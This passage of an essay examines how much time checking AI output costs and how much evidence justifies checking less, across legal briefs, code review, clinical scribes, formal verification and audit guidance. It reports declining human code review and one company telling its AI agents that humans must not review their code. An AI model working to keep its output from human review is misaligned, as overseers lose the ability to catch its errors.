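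Lawyers already verify cases, and a lawyer who does her own research reads most of them as she finds them. In a comment on the critique, a lawyer with more than 30 years in practice replies that AI creates a new burden, because it can take a long time to confirm that an invented case doesn't exist. That is right, but only for the invented cases. If two of the 30 authorities are invented and each takes half an hour to rule out, the lawyer loses an hour.

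Better technology helps less than the critic suggests. The lawyer doesn't know which authorities are bad, so she has to check all 30 whether the tool got one wrong or ten. A more accurate tool saves her checking time only if she has enough evidence of its accuracy to check fewer of them.

Lawyers should subtract the hours they spend checking AI's work from the hours it saves, and they should expect the smallest gains on documents full of claims that each need a separate check. Whether the gain is "often negligible" depends on how many hours AI saves and how many the checking takes.

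### The cost of checking one brief

Suppose the AI tool saves the lawyer 8 hours of research and writing. Checking 30 authorities at 10 minutes each takes 5 hours, which leaves a net saving of 3 hours. If she then spends 4 hours searching independently for cases the tool left out, the work takes her 1 hour longer than it would have without the tool.

These figures are assumptions, so the table varies the time spent on each authority and holds the time saved at 8 hours.

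| Minutes per authority | Time for all 30 | Net result without the search | Net result with the 4-hour search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 hours | 7.5 hours gained | 3.5 hours gained |
| 5 | 2.5 hours | 5.5 hours gained | 1.5 hours gained |
| 10 | 5 hours | 3 hours gained | 1 hour lost |
| 20 | 10 hours | 2 hours lost | 6 hours lost |
| 60 | 30 hours | 22 hours lost | 26 hours lost |

The lawyer breaks even at 16 minutes per authority without the search and at 8 minutes with it.

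The time spent checking each authority is the assumption that matters most. It could be anything from a minute to an hour, depending on what the lawyer means by checking, and most of the rules on human oversight leave that to her. The 8 hours for writing the brief is the largest figure, so a 25% error there would change the result by 2 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for the authorities and 1 hour for the search. But she probably knows roughly how long a brief takes her to write.

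Above the Law gives a similar example, in which a language model does research that would have taken a lawyer 10 hours and returns 25 citations. Its estimate, also a guess, is that checking them could take eight hours or more, or about 19 minutes each. At that rate the 30 authorities would take 9.5 hours, and the lawyer would lose time even without searching for omissions.

Firms can also overstate the time that checking AI work adds by counting checks they would have made anyway. If this firm used to spend 2 hours checking the citations in every brief, only 3 of the 5 hours of checking are extra. Using AI then saves 5 hours without the search for omissions and 1 hour with it.

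### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so they offer some of the best data on checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been accepted, normally after colleagues review them.

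He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

As the amount of code doubled, human review became less thorough. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests covered by AI review bots rose from about 19% to about 84%.

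After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than the same author's other pull requests from the same month. That figure includes waiting time, so it doesn't mean reviewers did 20% more work on each one.

Yuvaraj predicts that producing more with AI will require more verification. At this company, people verified a smaller share of what they produced. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems, so the company may have avoided extra work or only postponed it. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound.

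The average monthly cost of Claude Code per developer submitting pull requests rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A calculation that counts only hours, like the one for the brief, leaves out this cost.

Other developers described similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They reported that AI had made review more of a burden because pull requests were larger, more numerous and often worse, and that tired reviewers skimmed or skipped them. They also found AI review tools helpful for understanding changes and deciding where to look. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

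*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. It may therefore reflect the habits of a few heavy AI users rather than general carelessness about AI.

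### How long clinicians spend on AI drafts

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *For the record*, a review of the technology, reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, but that few studies measure this work. The editing can be worthwhile, since human review of notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

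*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates the time saved on 248 notes. Typing the final notes from scratch at 52 words a minute would take 17.4 hours, while reading the AI's drafts would take 3.1 hours. But the doctors added 18,140 words to the drafts, which would take 5.8 hours to type at the same speed. That reduces the saving to about 8.5 hours, or two minutes per note.

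These times come from assumed reading and typing speeds, and nobody timed the doctors. The reading estimate allows about 45 seconds per note, enough to read it but not to compare it with the recording. If the doctors had spent 4.5 minutes on each draft, as in the simulations, they would have needed 18.6 hours, more than the estimate for typing the notes from scratch. The comparison is rough because the notes and settings differed, but it shows that a few minutes of checking per note can easily cancel the time saved.

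*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which used records of how long clinicians spent in the patient record system. Of the 8,581 clinicians studied at five American institutions, 1,809 adopted AI scribes. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes and their total time in the system by 13.4 minutes, relative to the change among their colleagues.

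Those savings already account for any checking the clinicians did in the system, but they don't show how thorough that checking was. A doctor who sees 16 patients in eight hours would save about 50 seconds per patient. If she had been skimming the notes and a new policy required one more minute of checking on each, she would lose the whole saving.

The time saved also varies by doctor. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one doctor reported saving 15 minutes a day, another reported saving about two hours a week, and a third found the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

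### Who pays for the checking

Often one person saves time by using AI and another has to check the work. At the software company, developers produced more code, which their reviewers then had to check. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that the extra output concentrates maintenance work on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

Checking an AI tool's work can cost more than the tool saves, even when it takes fewer hours. Suppose the tool saves a junior lawyer 8 hours, and a partner spends 5 hours checking the authorities. If the junior costs the firm £60 an hour and the partner £200, the firm saves £480 and spends £1,000. A paralegal at £40 an hour could check that the cases exist and the quotations match, leaving the partner to judge whether they support the argument. If the paralegal takes over 2 of the 5 hours, checking costs £680, which is still more than the firm saved.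 The added cost is lower if the partner would have spent some of that time checking the junior's own draft anyway.

Small firms are also at a disadvantage because testing a tool takes the same time however many briefs a firm files. If a proper test takes 40 hours, a firm that files 400 similar briefs before the next update spends 6 minutes per brief on testing. A firm that files 10 spends 4 hours per brief, which is more than the 3 hours it hoped to save on each. Williams argues that a lawyer who can't test a tool has no basis for verifying less, and must either verify everything or accept significant risk.

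Legal aid bodies usually work within fixed budgets, so each hour they spend checking AI output is an hour they can't give to another client. If they use AI to take on more clients and don't check its output properly, the clients suffer the consequences of the mistakes, and they can rarely afford a second opinion.

People without lawyers have to do all the checking themselves, usually without legal training or a subscription to a citator. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit users' accounts of getting legal advice from AI. Most users didn't mention verifying the advice before acting on it. Some may have checked without saying so, but the pattern isn't surprising when an invented case looks real and a proper check takes skills they don't have.

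When someone files a document without checking it, the opponent and the court have to check it instead. In the Nova Scotia appeal, the father avoided paying for a genuine transcript, and the mother's lawyer had to expose the false one.

### Links to the exact passage

Checking takes less time if the AI tool links each claim to the passage that supports it, because the lawyer can judge the passage without having to find it first. A similar tool cut the American court reviewers' time by up to 34% on some requirements. If the lawyer saved as much on her authorities, checking them would take 3.3 hours instead of 5. Even with the 4-hour search for omissions, she would save about 40 minutes overall instead of losing an hour.

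A link helps only if it opens the published judgment, because an AI-generated copy of the passage could contain the same mistake as the brief. The lawyer also has to read the text around the passage, since the judge may have been summarising an argument she went on to reject, or may have added an exception two paragraphs later. Links don't help the lawyer find cases that the tool left out.

### Machine-checked proofs

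Programmers can sometimes use mathematical proof instead of human checking. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. This also answers Yuvaraj's doubt about automated checking, at least for software, because a proof checker, unlike a language model, accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules.

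The main obstacle to formal software verification used to be that a proof could take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that the code would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that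 the fuzz tests missed.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but nobody has to read them because the proof checker checks them automatically. For this kind of error, verification no longer takes more human time as the code grows.

A person still has to decide whether the proved property is the one that matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 specified points where a test enters the code, and that the code is assumed to run on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. An engineer relying on the proofs has to check whether her program uses the library in a way they cover and whether her computers resemble the model.

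She also has to ask whether a crash is the failure she is worried about. A library that a hospital uses to read dates could pass a no-crash proof and still swap the day and the month, so that patients get the wrong appointments. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs: the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. Before anyone can prove that a program has no such bug, someone has to state that rule explicitly.

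People who see the word "verified" can easily overlook what was checked. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues reproduced an existing method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of simple tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state any result that the code had to produce, and only 1.9% tied the proof to a separately defined specification. The checker had confirmed more basic properties, such as that the programs would finish running.

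A weak specification can be just as misleading. In an example from the same paper, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the proof is still valid. Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system that always tied the proof to a specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed tests the system hadn't seen.

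Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Dafny results support their conclusion.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes doing that work only once for each type of task. A person defines how to generate specifications for the whole type, and machines then check any number of results. This is plausible for translating programs from one language to another, because every translation must meet the same requirement of behaving like the original. It is less plausible for a hospital's record system, where each new feature may have its own rules about who can see what.

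*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes extending the method to law. A language model would write legal arguments in a formal language, and a deterministic checker would reject any argument that doesn't follow. This could help with the reasoning in a brief, which is among the hardest parts to check. But the checker would take the rules and facts as given. If someone had formalised a judgment wrongly, every argument that relied on it could pass, and the lawyer would have to read the judgment to find the error.

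## How much evidence about a tool allows less checking

The lawyer could save hours by checking only some of her 30 authorities, or by checking all of them less closely. To justify either, she needs a reason to think that what she skips is sound.

A lawyer who opens a judgment and finds the quoted sentence in it has evidence about that one quotation. Her firm can get evidence about the tool itself by running it on old briefs. If it runs the tool on 200 briefs and finds 20 wrong quotations out of 4,000, she can expect about one wrong quotation in every 200. She still can't know from the test which of today's quotations is wrong, or whether any of them is.

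Evidence about the tool can therefore replace some checks on individual outputs only where an occasional error is tolerable. The lawyer can tolerate an error in a list of research ideas for her own use. But one invented case in a brief can lead to a sanction, and even a 1% error rate gives a 26% chance of at least one bad authority among 30 if the errors are independent. Williams similarly treats a fabricated citation in a filed brief as a different kind of failure from software missing 5% of the relevant documents in a lawsuit.

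### What counts as a "reasonable basis"

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 explicitly allows lawyers to check less in some circumstances. A lawyer may need to verify less when she uses an AI tool "designed specifically for the practice of law" or one for a discrete legal task, such as generating ideas, particularly where her prior experience with the tool "provides a reasonable basis for relying on its results". The quoted wording comes from a National Law Review article, which quotes a Mississippi ethics opinion that repeats the ABA's sentence word for word.

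The article calls this guidance wrong. That seems too harsh for idea generation, because a lawyer will research an idea before it goes into a brief, and a bad one does little harm. But the fact that a tool was made for lawyers is a poor reason to trust it. In the study Yuvaraj cites, such tools gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. That leaves the lawyer relying mainly on her own experience with the tool. Whether that experience justifies less checking depends on what she tested, on which task, how recently and with which version.

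Experience with a tool is evidence about its reliability only if somebody compared its output with a reference source and counted the errors. If a lawyer has filed 50 AI-drafted briefs without a complaint but never opened the judgments they cite, she knows only about errors that an opponent or a judge happened to find. Some common measures of performance have the same weakness. A New York bar report tells legal aid organisations to track the share of AI outputs that reviewers accept the first time, but as Williams points out, a high share could mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

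The task matters because a tool can be good at one job and bad at a similar one. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now asks it to draft arguments from a larger set of long documents. The lawyer then uses a tool adapted to one state's law to draft filings for another state. The work may feel much the same to her, but she hasn't seen how the tool performs on either new task. The format of the documents can matter too, since good results on clean text don't carry over to a 500-page scanned record.

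Test results also go out of date. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 produced bad citations at five times the rate of the earlier GPT-4o, so a firm that relied on tests of the older model would have underestimated the newer one's error rate. Recording the version's name is not quite enough, because a supplier can change a model without renaming it. An easy precaution is to rerun a small fixed set of old tasks every month and check whether the results have changed.

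A lawyer who has a reasonable basis for checking less should be able to state it in a sentence or two. For example, she might say that in October the tool's current version produced 600 quotations for employment briefs, a paralegal compared each with the published judgment, and three were wrong. That might support a lighter check on quotations in employment briefs, but it gives her no reason to stop searching for cases the tool missed, because nobody tested for those.

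### "Sufficient appropriate" evidence in auditing

Auditors have an older and more developed standard. Before an auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts, she needs "sufficient appropriate" evidence. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. She needs more evidence where the risk of a serious error is higher, and she can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of it.

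Auditing also uses the phrase "reasonable basis". A notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, describes amendments to auditing standards on the use of software to analyse electronic data. The amendments aim to make auditors less likely to issue a report without sufficient appropriate evidence to provide a reasonable basis for it. An auditor can therefore judge whether her basis is reasonable by checking whether her evidence is sufficient and appropriate, and a lawyer reading Opinion 512 could use the same test.

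By that test, 50 briefs without a complaint are a fair amount of evidence, but of poor quality. Five quotations checked against the judgments are reliable evidence, but too little of it. The 600 quotations are better in both amount and quality, but they don't show whether the tool overlooks controlling cases.

According to CalCPA, the professional society for accountants in California, an auditor must also know whether a tool makes exact calculations or works from probabilities before she can judge its output. If the company under audit supplied the data, she must get evidence that the data are accurate and complete, because even a perfect analysis of an incomplete list of invoices gives the wrong total. The lawyer has the same problem if her tool searches a database that lacks recent judgments.

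The comparison between auditors and lawyers is limited because an audit only has to give reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement. An auditor can therefore leave small errors alone, but a lawyer needs every citation to be correct.

### The FRC's three risks and four sources of confidence

In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, applied this way of thinking to AI in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*. The guidance is for the central teams in audit firms that build AI tools and write the methods for using them. According to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, a working group that includes eight audit firms helped develop it, and the FRC aimed to codify good practice it had seen. The guidance is therefore likely to be workable, though firms that help write guidance may not ask for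 much more than they already do.

The FRC separates three risks to the quality of an audit:

- The output may be deficient. It may contain invented information, leave something out, distort a meaning, reason badly or contradict itself.
- People may misuse an output that is perfectly good. Suppose a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.
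- The firm's method may not comply with auditing standards, even though the tool works and the staff use it as instructed.

The risk of a non-compliant method is easy to overlook. A tool might read all 10,000 of a company's contracts where an auditor would have tested 50, but its findings about each contract may be less conclusive than the auditor's. A firm that assumes the larger number means better evidence has considered whether the evidence is sufficient but not whether it is appropriate. Testing the tool's accuracy wouldn't reveal that mistake or stop anyone from misreading a list of leases.

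For deficient output, the FRC describes four sources of "appropriate confidence":

- Design. The firm can break a task into steps, make the tool cite its sources and control when updates go in.
- Certification, which here means testing a tool and approving it for use. It has nothing to do with signing a document.
- Staff education and governance. The firm teaches staff when and how to use the tool and may restrict them to prompts that specialists have written.
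- Human review and oversight. Someone competent inspects the output or, with an agent, approves steps along the way.

The guidance on approving tools covers most of what Opinion 512 leaves open. A firm approves a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising minutes doesn't extend to contracts. Its tests may cover ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. They may also cover a wide variety of other cases, because it is hard to predict where an AI tool will do badly. The firm may retest the tool after an update that materially changes its performance, when the firm wants to use it for something materially different, when problems appear, when standards change, or because time has passed. It may also test individual components, but these tests are not enough, because information can become distorted as it passes between components that each work properly.

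How much human review the firm needs depends on the other three sources. If a tool does consistently well in tests and the staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that less review may be appropriate. If staff write their own prompts, the firm's tests are a less reliable guide to how the tool will perform, so the firm may need more review. It may also need more if it can't evaluate the information the tool draws on. A firm may also release a tool to a few teams before fully approving it, and those teams often carry out the full traditional procedure as well. This saves no time at first, but it gives the firm an independent answer to compare with each output.

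The FRC does not quantify the trade-off, but we can do so with the formula for residual error. Suppose a firm will accept errors in no more than 0.5% of items after review. The table shows what share of the tool's errors the firm's reviewers would have to catch.

| Tool's error rate | Detection rate the firm needs |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% |
| 3% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0% |

The firm has to be confident about the figure in the left column before it relaxes the review. If the firm estimates an error rate of 1% from its test but the true rate is 3%, reviewers who catch half the errors will leave an error rate of 1.5%, three times the 0.5% the firm meant to accept.

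The four sources are not equally good substitutes for one another. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered the doctors' scores despite their training. A firm that reviews less because its staff have attended a course is giving up a check for a benefit it probably hasn't measured.

The FRC also leaves firms to use their professional judgement on how many tests to run, what error rate to accept and how long a result remains valid, because the right amount of confidence depends on what people will do with the output. On the FRC's own website, for example, an AI tool converted the FRC factsheet from a PDF into a web page, which has a warning at the top that no human has verified it and a reference to the original. This is defensible for a factsheet when readers can easily check the official version.

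### Why the auditor reads the minutes but not every contract

The FRC works through two examples at an imaginary firm. In one, the auditor still reads everything the tool has read, but in the other she doesn't.

Auditors read the minutes of a company's board meetings to find signs of risk. The firm's tool splits the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings and combines the results. The firm prompts it to include anything doubtful and to cite the passage behind each point. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and doesn't require perfect accuracy.

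The auditor must then read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She looks more closely at the cited passages where the summary conflicts with what she knew about the company or affects her assessment of risk. The firm considered whether a more elaborate tool might make this reading unnecessary, but it doubted that current models would be consistent enough and judged that having the auditor read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. It would have tolerated fewer mistakes in testing before approving a tool if nobody were going to read the minutes afterwards.

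The tool helps the auditor by pointing her to the passages that deserve the most attention, and perhaps by connecting remarks from different meetings that she would have read weeks apart. It probably doesn't save her much reading.

The contract example concerns revenue. An auditor usually tests a sample of contracts to see whether the company has recorded its revenue correctly, and the firm wants a sample that contains the riskier ones. Its tool works in four steps:

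1. It extracts terms from each contract that may indicate risk, such as bonuses, refunds or an unusually long duration.
2. It evaluates the terms that need interpretation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods or services over time.
3. It calculates a risk score for each contract.
4. It selects every contract whose score is above a set threshold, and the auditor tests those.

Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract. The auditor considers whether the selection fits what she knows about the company, and the tool refers uncertain points to her. The firm therefore depends heavily on its tests. It tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool, on contracts from various sectors with different terminology. It also includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts to check whether the tool refers them to a person.

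To decide how reliably the tool must pick out risky contracts, the firm considers how much assurance it wants about revenue, how much its other procedures provide, and how thoroughly the auditor will test each contract in the sample. If the tool falls short, the firm can lower the threshold, which brings more contracts into the sample and makes it less likely that the firm will miss a risky one. Since no reviewer corrects the scores, the FRC regards performance in testing as a good proxy for performance in use, but this holds only if the contracts in the test resemble the client's.

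The example is weakest on the contracts that the tool leaves out. Suppose a client has 1,000 contracts and the tool selects 60. If the tool selects a harmless contract, the auditor only wastes some time checking it, but if it leaves out a risky one, she will probably never open it. The FRC wants her to stay alert, while testing the 60, for signs that the other 940 are riskier than expected. She would learn more about what the tool missed by opening a few of the 940 at random, but the example doesn't include that step.

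Even so, the firm has better reasons to rely on its tests of this tool than on its tests of the one that summarizes board minutes. This tool only selects contracts, which the auditor then tests properly, and the sampling method it replaces would also have missed some risky ones. But a year of board minutes is usually short enough to read, and an omission from the summary could distort the risk assessment that shapes the rest of the audit.

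The lawyer's brief resembles the minutes because she has only 30 judgments to open, and after she files, the next people to check them will be her opponent and the judge. The contract example would be a better guide if her client were buying a shopping centre and she used AI to decide which of its 5,000 old leases and supply agreements to read first.

### The American position

Some American audit firms began with a simpler rule. They expected supervisors who review AI-assisted work to "apply the same level of diligence" as they would to any other work. *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (July 2024) reports this from conversations with several firms about generative AI. It was written by staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The staff were describing the firms' expectations, not setting a PCAOB rule or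 speaking for the Board.

"The same level of diligence" could mean the same standard of quality or the same steps. The same steps may not be enough, because a supervisor who skims a junior's memo on an accounting rule relies partly on the junior having read the rule. If she skims an AI draft in the same way, perhaps nobody has read the rule. For a tool with excellent results on a narrow task, the usual review might be more than the firm needs. The FRC's approach allows for more or less review than usual, depending on what the firm knows about the tool.

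In 2024 a uniform rule was a sensible default. The firms that spoke to the PCAOB staff were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, and some didn't allow it in audit procedures. They had little evidence to justify a different level of review.

The PCAOB still has no auditing standard specific to AI, and none is on its agenda. Its current list of projects, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes research on data and technology. The staff also plan guidance on how auditors and the companies they audit use "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. Amendments to QC 1000, the PCAOB's quality control standard for audit firms, take effect on 15 December 2026. Thomson Reuters reports that requests for clear guidance on the practical use of AI were among the main themes of the comment letters the PCAOB received this year.

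The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards cover audits of private companies, is at a similar stage. Its questions and answers on technology in audits, *TQA Section 8400.01−.08* (2026), are expressly nonauthoritative. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the AICPA's standards board is considering what guidance on generative and agentic AI may be needed.

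*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a practice aid that the AICPA also issued in October. Auditors remain responsible for supervision, review and conclusions. The partner in charge of an audit has to understand the AI tools her team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly. The AICPA plans to add more questions and answers on auditors' own use of AI. Until then, confirming that the firm approved a tool gives the partner about as much evidence as the firm gathered by testing the tool before approval.

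### Williams on process in place of evidence

Williams doubts that lawyers have the evidence they would need to check less. His argument draws on the court rules, policies and bar association reports that govern legal AI in New York, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers' duties require appropriate reliance on their tools.
2. For that, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at her task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them.
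3. For most legal tasks, nobody has gathered this evidence. The few existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time, and their methods differ too much for comparison.
4. Courts and bar associations have filled the gap with process, such as training, written policies, pilots and human review.

He concludes that the duties remain in force although lawyers lack the means to fulfil them.

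The New York State Bar Association's AI committee told lawyers to vet their tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security", although it acknowledged that independent benchmarks were not available and questioned whether anyone can supervise a tool without understanding it. The association's report on access to justice directs legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates. The state court system's technology division approves AI tools for judges and staff, but its approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. At least one judge has improvised experiments on a tool's reliability while deciding a dispute.

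One way to separate evidence from process is to ask whether a record would be different if the tool were worse. A training certificate, a written policy and a partner's signature would look the same whether the tool got 1% of citations wrong or 20%, so they are not evidence about the tool. Test results would change, and so would the results of human review if reviewers record what they find and don't miss most of the errors.

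By this measure, the FRC's four sources of confidence mix evidence with process. Tests of the tool are evidence, but staff education and governance are mostly process. An audit firm could document many courses and policies and still know very little about how often its tool is wrong. Williams's criticism therefore applies beyond law, although the FRC does give testing a central place.

Williams's conclusion is too broad in one respect. A lawyer who opens all 30 judgments doesn't need to know the tool's error rate, because she has direct evidence about each authority. Williams himself says that she must verify whatever she can verify independently. To justify checking fewer citations, she would need evidence that nobody has about the tool. That evidence also matters when full verification would mean redoing the work, as it might for an argument or a search for missing cases.

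He is mostly right about the state of research. He examines the main studies of legal AI and finds that only the software that sorts documents in litigation has been measured well. His rules and reports come almost entirely from one state, as he acknowledges, but lawyers in other states don't have the unpublished error rates either.

### Local tests and professional experience

The best reply to Williams is that lawyers can produce evidence themselves. A firm learns something about a tool by trying it on its own briefs, and so does a lawyer who has corrected its drafts for a year. Professionals routinely rely on this sort of knowledge, as when a partner decides how closely to read a junior's work from her experience with the junior, without a published study of error rates.

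Williams accepts that pilots are a form of evidence gathering, but objects that firms don't record them, don't share the results and use whatever documents are at hand. He thinks the evidence should be shared, lasting and specific to the task.

A firm's local test can be more specific to the task than any test a university publishes, because it uses the firm's own documents. Williams accepts that no public benchmark will match the documents in most legal work, and he wants software that would let firms run standard tests on their own files. It is odd to expect any test to stay valid for long when suppliers revise their models every few months. A firm that lacks records can start keeping them right away.

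His point about sharing is stronger. Firms that test alone repeat each other's work, each in its own way, and a small firm or a legal aid office may not be able to afford a test at all. A bar association could publish a standard method and collect the results, so each office would need only a small test on its own documents. The FRC similarly holds that a firm may learn a good deal about a tool from outside assurance but may still want to test it for its own use.

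Professional experience with a tool should count for less than local testing unless someone has kept count of the tool's errors. People can use a tool heavily without learning how well it works. In a 2026 survey that Williams cites, 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. Experience also reflects only the errors people notice, so a lawyer who catches half of a tool's mistakes will think it makes half as many as it does.

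A lawyer who already checks everything can collect evidence about her tool with little extra work by noting the result of each check. If she files 40 briefs a year with 30 authorities each, by the end of the year she will have a record of 1,200 authorities, with the date, the tool's version and the kind of any error. She might find that the tool had misquoted only two of them but had cited 36 for something the court never decided. Those results would justify having a paralegal check the quotations while she spends more of her own time on whether each case supports the sentence that cites it, but they wouldn't justify leaving any judgment unopened.

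Once she starts to check less, however, her record stops growing. If the next version of the tool misquotes one judgment in 20, she will find out in time only if somebody is still checking some of the quotations against the judgments.

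## When checking a sample is enough

The error rate the firm wants to rule out determines how many quotations somebody has to keep checking. If a random sample contains no errors, a short calculation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a firm checks 300 randomly chosen citations from its AI tool's drafts against the published judgments and finds no errors. The tool may still make occasional mistakes, but the higher its error rate, the less likely a sample without errors becomes.

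If the true error rate is p, each citation has a 1 − p chance of being sound, and the chance that all n citations in a sample are sound is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate if it would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is therefore the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n randomly chosen items contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the rule to estimate an upper limit on how common a side effect could be when it never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact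 limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A test of 300 citations that finds no errors therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate. The table shows what the lawyer could conclude about a brief with 30 citations from error-free tests of different sizes.

| Clean citations in the test | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of at least one fault in the brief at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95% |
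| 100 | 3% | 59% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 8,900 | 0.03% | 1% |

The tool may be much better than these limits, but the tests can't show this. To show that the chance of a faulty brief is no more than 1%, the firm would need to check about 8,900 citations and find no errors. At 10 minutes each, that would take almost 1,500 hours. A lawyer who files 40 such briefs a year would need more than seven years of drafts to supply that many citations.

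The rule of three applies only when the sample contains no errors. If the firm finds three wrong quotations in 600, the observed error rate is 0.5%, but by the same reasoning the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.3%.

Sampling within a single brief is even less useful. If one of the 30 authorities is faulty and the lawyer opens 10 at random, she has a 67% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, she would have to open 29.

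### When the calculation fails

The calculation for the brief assumes that errors are independent. Suppose all 300 citations came from three long briefs, and the tool usually either gets a whole brief right or misunderstands the law and gets much of it wrong. The firm has then effectively tested only three items, and the highest plausible rate of faulty briefs is 63%. The firm could avoid this problem by counting whole briefs instead of citations. If it checked about 300 briefs and found no errors, the highest plausible rate of faulty briefs would be 1%, however errors cluster within a brief.

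The rule also applies only if the lawyer is using the tool the firm tested. A supplier's update can change the tool, and so can the firm's own improvements. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) requires that a tool be finalized before anyone looks at the results of the sample used to certify it. If the firm finds two errors, rewrites its instructions to the tool and runs the same 300 citations again, a clean result shows only that the new instructions work on those 300. The firm needs a fresh sample to learn how the tool performs on other citations.

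The same tool can be given different work. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out that the rule can be applied to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 20 of the firm's 300 citations came from tax briefs, the limit for tax briefs is about 14%.

Finally, the people checking the sample may miss errors. If they catch 80% of errors, the 1% limit rises to 1.25%. If they catch only 44%, as the experts did with the AI-scored teaching videos, it rises to 2.3%. A firm can make this correction only if it knows roughly what share of errors its checkers catch.

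### How lawyers measure technology-assisted review

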